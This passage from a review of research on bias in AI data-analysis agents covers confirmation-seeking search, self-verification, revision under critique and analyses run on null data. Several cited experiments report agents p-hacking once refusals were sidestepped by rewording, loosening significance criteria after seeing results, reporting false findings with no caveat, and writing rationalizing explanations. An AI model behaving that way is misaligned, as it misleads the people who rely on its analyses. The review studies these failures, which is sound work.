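Xiao and Yu's figures make it possible to tell a biased search from a biased verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed to find the opposing documents, but whenever it opened one, it rejected the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 found and opened them about two thirds of the time and still gave the wrong answer in nearly half of those runs. The GPT models may have missed the documents simply because they searched for the suggested name. With a hypothesis in the prompt, 79% of Luna's queries contained that name, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention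 it.

An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 40 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and by 30 in both Luna and GLM-5. The same instruction led MiniMax M2.5 to open more opposing evidence but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points, which suggests that reading opposing evidence doesn't help an agent that misjudges it.

These losses may reflect deference to the user, who supplied the hypothesis. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy then changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's change, an improvement, could be distinguished from chance. This is mildly reassuring about how agents treat their own guesses, but in a fictional world an agent has nothing to base a guess on and so has little to defend. Agents may find it harder to drop a conclusion they reached through an hour of data analysis.

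The first document an agent reads may matter more than its own guess. Xiao and Yu swapped the first two search results, so that the document with the wrong answer came either first or second. Putting that document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine models. When the prompt supplied all the evidence at once, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order.

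Researchers who study human decisions call the dead-end problem escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of what one has already invested. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of it. The model played a finance executive who invests \$10 million in one of two divisions, sees how it performs and then splits another \$20 million between them. After a failure, the model gave the failing division \$4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself and \$5.18 million if a predecessor had. People, by contrast, tend to give more when they made the first choice themselves.

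Other versions of the task did produce escalation. When two copies of the model decided as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another scenario, the model played a vice-president who had championed the failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. That scenario is poor evidence of bias because the character's stock options depended on the division, so a model playing the part well would favour it. The result for two equals is more worrying because people set up several agents to check one another.

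### Testing a guess and checking a solution

A recheck should include a test that the conclusion could fail. In the coffee discount example, the agent could compare sales at the two groups of shops in the weeks before the price cut. If the discount shops were already selling more coffee than usual, the discount did not cause the rise.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models test a guess with examples that don't fit it. They used a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to find the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers" can propose 4, 6, 8, which fits the guess, or 1, 3, 5, which doesn't. If the real rule is "increasing numbers", both triples fit the rule, but only 1, 3, 5 shows that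 the guess was wrong.

Across eleven model set-ups, the models ran between 14 and 72 tests that did not fit their current guess for every 100 that did. Models that ran more of these non-fitting tests found the rule more often. In Wason's original study, people whose first announced rule was correct had run 179 non-fitting tests for every 100 fitting ones, and those whose first rule was wrong had run 24.

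The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the answer is no, and these are the useful tests when the guess is too broad. Stronger models may also do better for unrelated reasons. With written reasoning, for instance, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 50 per 100 to 14. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. Prompts that asked for opposites, or for two complementary rules at once, raised the average success of the six set-ups with written reasoning from 42% to 56%. In the five set-ups without written reasoning, the two-rule prompt slightly lowered average success.

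Agents at work usually have to invent their own checks, whereas the rule game gives them outside feedback that is always accurate. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They identified when an agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official test on it, which let them compare the agent's own check with the test result.

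The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. When they reported an error, there was one in 93% of cases. But they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they caught. Even so, their work after the first complete solution raised the success rate by 25 points on average.

A passed check is weak evidence that a solution is correct. About 90% of correct solutions passed, but so did about 39% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the coffee agent's checks were equally good, a pass would raise the manager's 30% to 50%, about the same as the best of ten independent looks. These results don't show that motivation caused the missed errors. The ten agents in this comparison checked only their own solutions, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more errors in someone else's. An agent can also miss an error because it misunderstood the task the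 same way twice.

### Revising a finished analysis

In the largest experiment on agents that return to their own data analysis, the agents readily changed it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent estimated how six features of the market had changed. It then received written critiques from two AI reviewers and revised its report. Finally, it saw the five top-rated reports and could revise once more. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates at each stage, in percentage points per year.

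| Feature | First analysis | After critiques | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (a trading cost) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (traders' gross profit) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Many agents revised their analyses after reading the critiques, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. 42% of agents changed what they measured, 29% changed their statistical model and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point per year. The changes had no common direction. Gao and Xiao (2026) later analysed the same runs in *When AI Analysts Disagree* and found that 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

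The top-rated reports influenced the agents much more. The share of agents using one measure of price impact rose from 56% to 99%. For volatility, the share that treated 2020 and 2022 as special years rose from 1% to 96%.

In the oddest case, trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars had found growth of about 6% a year, while those that counted shares had found a decline of about 5%. Both are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period. Some of the top-rated reports used dollars and others used shares, yet 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars changed to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares changed to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Most agents therefore gave up a sound analysis, and often reversed their conclusion, for no good reason. Gao and Xiao describe this as imitation without understanding.

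The experiment had no group that revised its work without feedback, so some of the changes after the critiques may be ordinary variation between runs. The instructions also asked for revision, which an agent may take as a sign that something has to change. All 150 agents ran on two Anthropic models, and Gao and Xiao's check with 35 OpenAI Codex agents covered only the first analysis.

*CONFIRM* (2026) comes closer to rechecking a failed result. Its system for brain-imaging research puts each claim through a series of statistical checks and withholds any that fail. GPT-5.5 then had three rounds to revise the withheld claims, with up to five new analysis plans in each round. Revisions that passed the checks were then tested on separate data. When the model was told exactly which check had failed and which parts of the plan it had to leave alone, the share of revisions that held up on the separate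 data was about twice as large as when it was told only that the claim had failed. Asking the model to criticise its own analysis worked no better than telling it only that the claim had failed. But the system corrected for the number of attempts, so the result can't show what an agent would do if it had to keep count itself.

In the product-team experiment by He and colleagues, the model does choose what to report, but it starts without a conclusion, so it has nothing of its own to defend.

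### When agents stand firm and when they give way

Much of the difference between the model that never changes a visible answer and the 136 agents that abandon their measure of trading volume probably comes from what else each could see. In the latitude experiment, seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence too much, and seeing opposing advice lowered it too much. The model kept its answer when it saw only that answer, and gave way when it saw only the advice. When it saw both, its confidence was on average just 0.09 above the Bayesian value, compared with 0.30 below when it saw only the advice. The two errors offset each other here, but they may not in a given case.

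If this carries over to data analysis, the coffee agent's behaviour should depend heavily on how the manager asks. A bare request to double-check gives the agent no new information about coffee sales, so nothing contradicts its report. If the manager adds that a colleague found no effect, the agent may drop a sound result, even though the only new information is the colleague's unexplained verdict. It is harder to predict how an agent will treat unwelcome output from its own code, such as the coffee agent's 0.5%. That output contradicts the report but doesn't come from another person or model, and none of these experiments measures how much weight agents give it.

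Keeping a record seems to stop agents from giving in too easily. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents wrote down their main claims, the checks behind each one and their confidence before they read a user's complaint. They then gave in to unfounded complaints less often and could correct a real mistake without rewriting work they had already tested. But when agents wrote such a record at every step while still building a program, they tended to commit to an unfinished draft.

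The simplest explanation for the stubbornness is that language models continue a text in keeping with what it already contains. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates this tendency by placing a "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and then asking a different question. The first answer shifts the odds of the second, although nothing in the conversation requires the two answers to agree. Removing one component of the models' internal activity eliminated at least 86% of this influence. In 16 of 19 models trained to follow instructions, the removal left the answers to at least 90% of standalone questions unchanged, so the influence is largely separable from what the models know.

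Models' explanations also conform to their earlier choices. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models picked an option at random, and researchers put that pick into the conversation. The models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time, and their explanations supported it. Because the pick was random, those explanations can't have described how it was made. An agent's account of why it dropped two holiday weeks deserves similar caution.

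Another possible explanation is that a model has the same blind spots when it checks its work as when it did the work, so it makes the same mistake twice. This may well explain many of the errors that terminal agents miss, but it can't explain the inflated ratings of failing code, because in a fresh conversation the ratings separated failing code from working code almost perfectly.

A model may also settle on an answer before it starts writing its reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option. The most effective hint was an answer already in the model's own turn, which worked better than an expert's suggestion or a label in the prompt's formatting. The prompt with this hint also asked the model to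 explain its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained a classifier on the models' internal activity. Before a model wrote any reasoning, the classifier could predict a motivated response about as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards. In these cases the reasoning seems to justify a choice more than it produces one. These predictions are only probabilistic, though, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. An agent that analyses data also gets results it could not have known when it began. Its early leaning can't determine those results, but it may determine whether the agent accepts them or runs another regression.

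## Experiments in which agents are given a belief or a wished-for result

When asking for a recheck, the coffee manager may hint at the answer by mentioning a long-held faith in discounts, saying that the board is hoping for good news, or simply asking the agent to find support for the 4% figure. Researchers have given agents all three kinds of prompt and compared the resulting analyses. A stated belief leaves the agent free to report whatever it finds, whereas an instruction to seek support makes a favourable result part of the task. An agent that obeys such an instruction may do a lot of damage, but it is more surprising if an agent drifts towards an answer that nobody told it to reach.

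### Asking for the result outright

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed the data behind four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Eight prompts combined two framings of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. According to a summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. Rewording the requests weakened those refusals. The agents then searched systematically through specifications, and they inflated the estimates most where the study's design left the most choices open.

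The agents recognised p-hacking when a request made it obvious, but rewording the request could still get them to do it. This limits the protection, because people who want a particular result rarely think of what they are doing as p-hacking. Simmons and colleagues recalled that nobody in their own field thought of dropping a variable as fraud.

Bertran and colleagues compared the effect of giving agents a belief with the effect of telling them to look for support for the hypothesis, in one experiment of 4,946 runs. They used three datasets: the football referee data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. With the surveys, agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The prompt always fixed the quantity to estimate, so agents couldn't disagree merely by answering different questions.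 Four models worked under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the agent to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and one told it to be confident that it was true. The other two told the agent to look for support, and the stronger of them openly encouraged p-hacking.

Runs given the strongest instruction to seek support judged the hypothesis supported more often than runs given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 points in the programming trial. All four models showed this increase. Most of it came from the instructions to seek support. Results under the sceptical and confident prompts differed only modestly, and their p-values were hard to tell apart from those under the neutral prompt.

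The confident prompt pressed the agent in two ways, by assigning it a belief and by giving the user a stake in the answer, since it said the user needed the analysis for a paper. But it only added a few lines about what to expect to the neutral prompt and kept that prompt's demands for rigour, while the confirmation-seeking prompts replaced the neutral text with a page of detailed directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect a short, casual wish would have if nothing else in the prompt changed.

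*Intelligence Without Integrity*, a 2026 paper on AI data analysis, defines an analyst's intelligence as the capacity to reach correct conclusions, and its integrity as the tendency to let evidence determine them rather than motive or framing. An analyst can be strong in one and weak in the other, as the exclusions in Bertran and colleagues' experiment suggest. Their AI auditor excluded 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under the neutral prompt and 48% under the strongest instruction, compared with 29% and 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet did cleaner work under the neutral prompt but was less reliable under pressure, possibly because it was better at carrying out a bad instruction.

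### A belief and ten rounds of analysis

Miao and colleagues gave agents beliefs without asking for any particular result, and the beliefs had a large effect. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph that stated a belief and then asked for a rigorous analysis. They gave each persona to 20 Claude Code agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 runs.

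Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten models, read the results and decided what to change, with access to the full record of earlier rounds. The instructions required it to vary the outcome, the measure of exposure, the sample, the controls and other choices. After the tenth round it had to pick one of its 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost \$1.68.

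On immigration, agents with the pro-immigration persona reported estimates that averaged 0.020 higher than those from agents with the anti-immigration persona. This means that for a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support for welfare programmes differed by an average of two percentage points. That gap is big for this dataset, because the middle 95% of all the estimates that agents logged on the question, after a review for serious errors, spanned only 0.040. The opposing personas also diverged in the expected directions on the other three questions.

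In the first round, however, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. A substantial gap opened gradually over the next nine rounds as the agents explored different kinds of model. It widened substantially when they chose a single model to report, because on every question the reported model was closer to the assigned belief than the average model of the tenth round.

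The gap appeared only after the agents had results to react to. If the personas had just given agents different preferences in method, it should have appeared in the first round. The delay is what one would expect to see in a log if the agents were following forking paths, choosing each analysis in light of earlier results.

The two agents mentioned earlier, which read the same small negative estimate differently, show one such reaction. Both had fitted simple regressions that pooled respondents from all countries. The anti-immigration agent reported consistently negative effects, such as a fall of 0.0020 in support for public healthcare for each extra percentage point of immigrants, or 0.0007 with individual controls. It took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent described its results as small, mostly negative and non-significant, and wrote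 that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds". It decided to add country and wave fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and allow for changes that affect all countries between surveys.

The pro-immigration agent raised a good objection. Countries with many immigrants differ from countries with few in wealth, history and much else, and a pooled regression can easily mix the effects of these differences with the effect of immigration. On this point, the agent with the unwelcome result was more careful, but we can't tell from its log whether it would have raised the same objection to a positive result.

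The agent's next step was also unlikely to help it reach the answer that matched its persona. Across the 4,392 logged specifications that passed review, adding country fixed effects made a positive estimate less likely (odds ratio 0.75), and pooling all countries made it more likely (odds ratio 1.4). So the agent probably couldn't predict which method would give the matching answer. Even without that ability, a search can become biased if the agent examines results that don't fit more closely and accepts those that do more readily.

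Over many rounds, the agents did find the choices that suited their personas. The most important was how to measure immigration, such as by stock (the share of residents born abroad) or by flow (recent migration). Stock measures had a strong tendency to give negative estimates (odds ratio for a positive estimate 0.11), while flow measures tended to give positive ones (5.3). Pro-immigration agents were more likely than anti-immigration agents to use flows (odds ratio 2.2) and less likely to use stocks (0.62). The same tendency held across the other analytic choices. The more positive the results a choice tended to give, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (rank correlation 0.72).

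Miao and colleagues compare the agents' gap of 0.020 with a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams who had analysed the same surveys, and conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of it. That percentage depends on the disputed human gap described earlier. The two gaps may also have different causes, because Miao and colleagues labelled the human teams by how strongly they had believed the hypothesis beforehand, but gave the agents personas with strong political opinions about immigration law.

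The agents looked far more partisan than the humans when judged by statistical significance. The Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant. The average Z statistic differed by 5.7 between the opposing agents, but by only 0.6 between the opposing human teams.

### Steady estimates and changing verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question and got a different answer. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three prompts. One prompt was neutral. Another opened by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to try other defensible analyses and select the results that best matched that hypothesis. In each run, the agent wrote a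 plan, ran its statistical models and wrote a conclusion, which the researchers coded as supporting the hypothesis or not.

| Agent | Prompt | Estimates significantly in the hypothesis's favour | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Stated belief | no detectable change | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
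| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Stated belief | no detectable change | 4 of 20 |
| Codex | Told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief barely changed the agents' estimates. For both agents, the average standardised estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007, a slight change in the opposite direction to the belief. In the earlier many-analyst study, human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, and teams with moderate views averaged −0.001.

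The belief seemed to change the agents' methods, but none of the individual changes was statistically detectable, and some may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models. Codex kept roughly the same countries and added fixed effects more often. These changes had little in common with each other, or with the choices that separated anti-immigration human teams from neutral ones.

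The experiment also provides only limited evidence that the stated belief had no effect on verdicts. Claude Code's support rate rose from 10% to 25% under the stated belief. With 20 runs per prompt, an approximate 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The experiment rules out an effect as large as that of the explicit instruction, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

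The explicit instruction raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive from 10% to 90% but barely changed the distribution of its estimates. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip in verdicts mainly to plans that lacked a decision rule, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 Claude Code plans contained a rule. When the prompt instructed the agent to seek support, 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 plans without a rule led to a verdict of support.

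The paper's own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support, and both supportive verdicts came from runs without one. Under the instruction, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have ended in support. One reason may be that the rules became easier to satisfy, since only two plans required a certain number of significant coefficients, down from six.

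In three runs the agent loosened its criterion more openly. In one, it declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction, a standard it introduced only after seeing them. In another, it had planned to rely on a composite measure, but the result was not significant and it used a looser count instead. In the third, it raised the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

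Codex's verdicts changed little under the instruction, but the share of its estimates that were significantly against the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of models. However, the drop is hardly evidence of a neutral search, because a steered search would be expected to produce fewer unfavourable results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

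### Why a belief mattered in one experiment and not another

The conflicting results of Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues matter for rechecks because a manager is far more likely to reveal a belief than to order an agent to p-hack. The two experiments share a question and much of their data but differ in nearly everything else. Bertran and colleagues' experiment is a useful third case.

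| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief against none | Opposing beliefs and a neutral prompt |
| Reminders of the belief | Every round | None | None |
| Required rounds of revision | Ten | None | None |
| Main outcome | One chosen estimate | All estimates, and the verdict | One primary estimate, and the verdict |
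| Effect of belief alone | Large | None detected | Modest |

One obvious difference between the two studies is the outcome they measured. Suppose an agent fits 50 models whose estimates scatter symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and it has to report one. If its persona leads it to pick an estimate one standard deviation above zero, it reports 0.01. An agent with the opposite persona reports −0.01, so the two differ by 0.02, about the gap that Miao and colleagues found. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the average of all the estimates, which would be zero for both agents, so their measure can't detect selection. Selection could still have shown up in their agents' verdicts, but a yes-or-no verdict is a coarse measure with only 20 runs.

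This can't be the whole explanation, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the average estimates had already separated by the tenth round, before anyone selected anything. Bertran and colleagues' agents also had to report a primary estimate, yet a stated belief changed their conclusions only modestly.

The remaining differences are the repeated rounds and the prompt used in them. Miao and colleagues told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of each of the ten rounds. The pro-immigration persona also included the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", which goes beyond stating a belief by telling the agent to let it guide its work. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the top of a long task. Agents with opposing beliefs barely differed in Miao and colleagues' first round, so an experiment that stopped there would also have found no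 effect of belief.

The direction of the belief may matter too. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration belief with no belief, but didn't test a pro-immigration one. In these surveys, most specifications give a negative estimate anyway (71% of those that Miao and colleagues kept), so an agent with an anti-immigration persona has little reason to look for another answer. A pro-immigration agent would have the most reason to look for one.

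Differences between models could also contribute, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models that Miao and colleagues used. But they found a similar gap with Codex running on GPT-5.4, so the gap isn't specific to Claude. They also found a gap after fixing in advance what every agent had to estimate, so it can occur even when agents can't choose the outcome and the measure of immigration.

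The repeated cycle of reading results and returning to the belief seems the most likely cause, with the forced choice of one model adding to it. Nobody has tested this directly, but running the ten rounds without the reminders would be a simple first test. An ordinary recheck probably falls between the two designs. The manager's opinion stays in the conversation without anyone repeating it, but the agent may go through many cycles of code and results and usually has to give one headline number at the end.

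### Facts and tone when the numbers are fixed

A model can also yield to pressure when it writes up the results. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear "sycophancy". In a statistical report it can be factual, meaning that the report misstates what the data show, or tonal, meaning that the conclusion is right but the wording makes the result sound better or worse than it is. If the discount raised coffee sales by a non-significant 0.5%, "the discount worked" would be a factual error, while "an encouraging early signal, though not yet significant" would be sycophantic only in tone.

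Balani and Panda gave a model finished summaries of results. The model ran no code, so the experiment isolates the verdict stage. The summaries described a clear effect, an apparent effect that disappeared after controlling for response length, a true null result in a large enough sample, and a null result in a sample too small to be conclusive. They prompted the model to read the results neutrally, to be honest, to find any positive signal, or to find only flaws. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, judged 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations of summary and prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses with a factual shift, then the percentage with a shift in tone.

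| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honesty | Positive signals | Only flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Explained away by a confounder | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| Null, large sample | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Null, small sample | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

When the prompt asked only for flaws, the model rejected a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. It left the numbers unchanged and cited the sample size, the suspicious uniformity of the effect across tasks, or the use of the same model as a judge. Each point was fair to raise, but together they led the model to the wrong conclusion about a strong and consistent result. In a recheck, pressure to find flaws can also make an agent reject a sound finding. A manager who wants to drop the discount could get this result by asking for a ruthless review.

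The 100% figure for the small-sample null is odd, because the error went against the user's wish. The prompt asked for positive signals, and most responses correctly declined to claim an effect. But they described the result as a clean or credible null, even though a sample of 24 couldn't distinguish a true null from an effect too small to detect. A measure that counted only false claims of success would have missed this error. The judge separately rated whether responses made a result look better than it was, and found that only 5 of the 480 did.

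By the percentages in the table, two combinations account for about two thirds of the factual shifts (59 out of 88), although Balani and Panda write that they account for nearly all of them. Another 21 come from the small-sample null under the prompt that asked only for flaws. Small samples therefore seem to be a general weak point, where pressure in either direction leads to errors.

The model made no factual errors about the confounded result in 120 responses. This may be because Balani and Panda's summary marked every part of that result as having failed the check, which left little room for interpretation, and the model never argued that a failed check didn't count. The real effect was also clearly marked, as having passed the same check, but the model could always find further reasons to doubt it.

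The figures for tone need more caution. The judge's instructions define a tone-only shift as one where the substantive conclusion is essentially correct, and a factual shift as one where it is wrong. Yet when the data showed a clear effect and the prompt asked for flaws, the judge marked 97% of responses as factual shifts and 100% as tone-only shifts, which appears to contradict those definitions. The tone figures are more believable where factual shifts were rare, as in the large-sample null. There, when the prompt asked for positive signals, the judge marked 90% of responses as tone-only shifts and none as factual shifts.

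Tone can matter to a manager who reads only the summary. But it is easier to discount than a wrong conclusion, and a reader who has the estimate and its interval can correct for it. Even a careful reader can't correct for the selection that Miao and colleagues measured, because the report leaves out the other 99 models.

### An assigned belief and a conclusion of the agent's own

Experiments that assign beliefs can show that a belief changes an agent's behaviour, and whether it affects the search, the selection or the verdict. They can't measure how strongly an agent holds on to a conclusion it reached by itself.

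When an agent is given a persona, it is hard to tell whether it is defending a belief or playing a role. If a prompt says that the agent is a scientist with strong views on immigration, an analysis that leans towards those views may only show that the agent is following the prompt. The same doubt applies to the vice-president who favoured a failing division in Barkett and colleagues' business scenario. An agent that has just estimated that discounts raised coffee sales by 4% isn't playing a role. It has code, output and a written report behind its claim, and no prompt has told it to defend them.

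A belief in the prompt also comes from the person in charge, so an agent that adopts it may be deferring to that person, much as the GPT models did in Xiao and Yu's search task when a user suggested a wrong answer. Asking the agents in that task to state their own guess first did no detectable harm, but in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment the model stuck to its own visible answer, though not to one credited to another model. Deference to a user and attachment to an earlier answer can therefore vary independently, and a large effect of one is little evidence about the other.

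An agent that is assigned a belief may only be acting, a problem that beliefs from training avoid. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the agents brought their own expectations about alcohol and vaccination rather than taking them from a persona. Three of the four agents changed where they searched longer when the same analysis began to contradict a different expectation. However, the agents had not drawn these expectations from data.

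Giving an agent a published result is closer to a recheck, because the agent can read a finished conclusion before it starts. Alizadeh et al. tested Claude Code and Codex on a benchmark of reproducing social science findings, and gave them the original paper in some runs. Access to the paper modestly improved their overall performance but introduced bias on tasks where reproduction was impossible. The conclusion was someone else's, so the result is more relevant to whether agents defer to a source than to whether they defend their own findings.

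An experimenter could randomise the first dataset to give agents a conclusion without giving them a role. Half of the agents would get coffee sales in which the discount clearly worked, and half would get sales in which it clearly didn't. Each agent would write a report, then recheck its answer on a second, ambiguous dataset, the same for all agents. Rational agents should differ somewhat in the recheck, because they have seen different evidence. To measure how much, the experimenter could give fresh agents the same first datasets and reports, labelled as a colleague's, and have them do the same recheck. If the original agents differed more than the fresh ones, the excess would be due to attachment to their own work.

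## Experiments on data that contain no real effect

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, so experiments on that question can only compare one group of agents with another. Data that contain no real effect allow a stricter test, because every significant finding in them is false. If an agent's code is correct, any rate of significant findings above 5% comes from how the agent chose what to report.

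The manager in the coffee example also needs this rate to judge a confirmation. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that researchers should measure it by running the whole analysis, including the step where the analyst picks a result, on data without the effect. Rerunning only the final regression would leave out the search that led to it.

### Asking for a compelling finding

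Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half at each site joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, at six and twelve months. As in real life, the outcomes depended on education, age and one another, but the programme affected none of them.

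The codebook fixed the type of regression and the standard errors. The agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the control variables. Its prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and invited it to compare outcomes, dates and groups. The agent also had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

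| Agent | Main finding significant | Opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Opening says the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 runs (98%) | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% | 54% |

The last two columns are shares of the reports with a significant main finding.

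Faulty tests don't explain these rates, because Luna's finished programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time on new null datasets. The rates don't depend on simulated data either. Luna's rate was 97% on data from three published economics studies, in which Gunsilius and colleagues had shuffled the treatment or invented one.

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 comparisons before the agent looks at any subgroup. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of null datasets. They are correlated, so the true figure is lower. Still, Opus's 54% is roughly what a simple search through the 18 might produce. Luna's 98% corresponds to about 76 independent tests.

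When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment, Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable runs. Because it did so almost as often without an effect, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, and the manager's estimate would stay at about 30% after hearing that Luna had found a significant result. Luna's choice of outcome was more informative. In 87 of the 99 runs with the smaller of two added effects, it picked an outcome that the programme really affected.

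The 54% and 74% figures overstate how badly Opus and Sonnet did. The prompt also required a program that reran only the chosen test and returned its p-value, so an agent could doubt its finding and still count as reporting a significant one. More than half of Opus's and Sonnet's significant reports said in their opening lines that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. If those reports are not counted, about a quarter of Opus's runs and a quarter of Sonnet's presented a false finding without saying at the start that it failed. The same calculation gives about 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna.

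Luna's behaviour also depended on the kind of pressure it faced. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment of Miao and colleagues, in which agents took on political personas. With Sonnet 4.6, the original model, they found a similar gap between the two personas. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna the gap disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. Luna's results thus did not follow an assigned belief, but it nearly always reported a finding when a team asked for one. The large effect of belief that Miao and colleagues saw may be limited to older models.

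### Neutral instructions

Asking agents for a compelling finding comes close to asking them to select results. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) gave agents a more open task. They received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and were asked to build a model that would forecast later returns better than the historical average. The instructions allowed them to conclude that no model would.

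In 110 samples with nothing to predict, Opus 5.5 expected its model to succeed in 34%, Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1-Terra in 44% and the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A standard regression test that corrected for all its comparisons gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples. This rate was above the test's nominal 5%, partly because these samples contained unusually many misleading predictors.

Nobody had told the agents to use a 5% significance threshold. The commercial agents said that a model would succeed exactly when they put its chances at 50% or more, which is a much weaker standard than statistical significance. Even by that standard, they were overconfident. Across samples with and without a real predictor, Opus gave the models it endorsed an average probability of success of 59%, but 41% of them beat the historical average on later data. Terra gave its endorsed models an average of 66%,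 but 35% succeeded.

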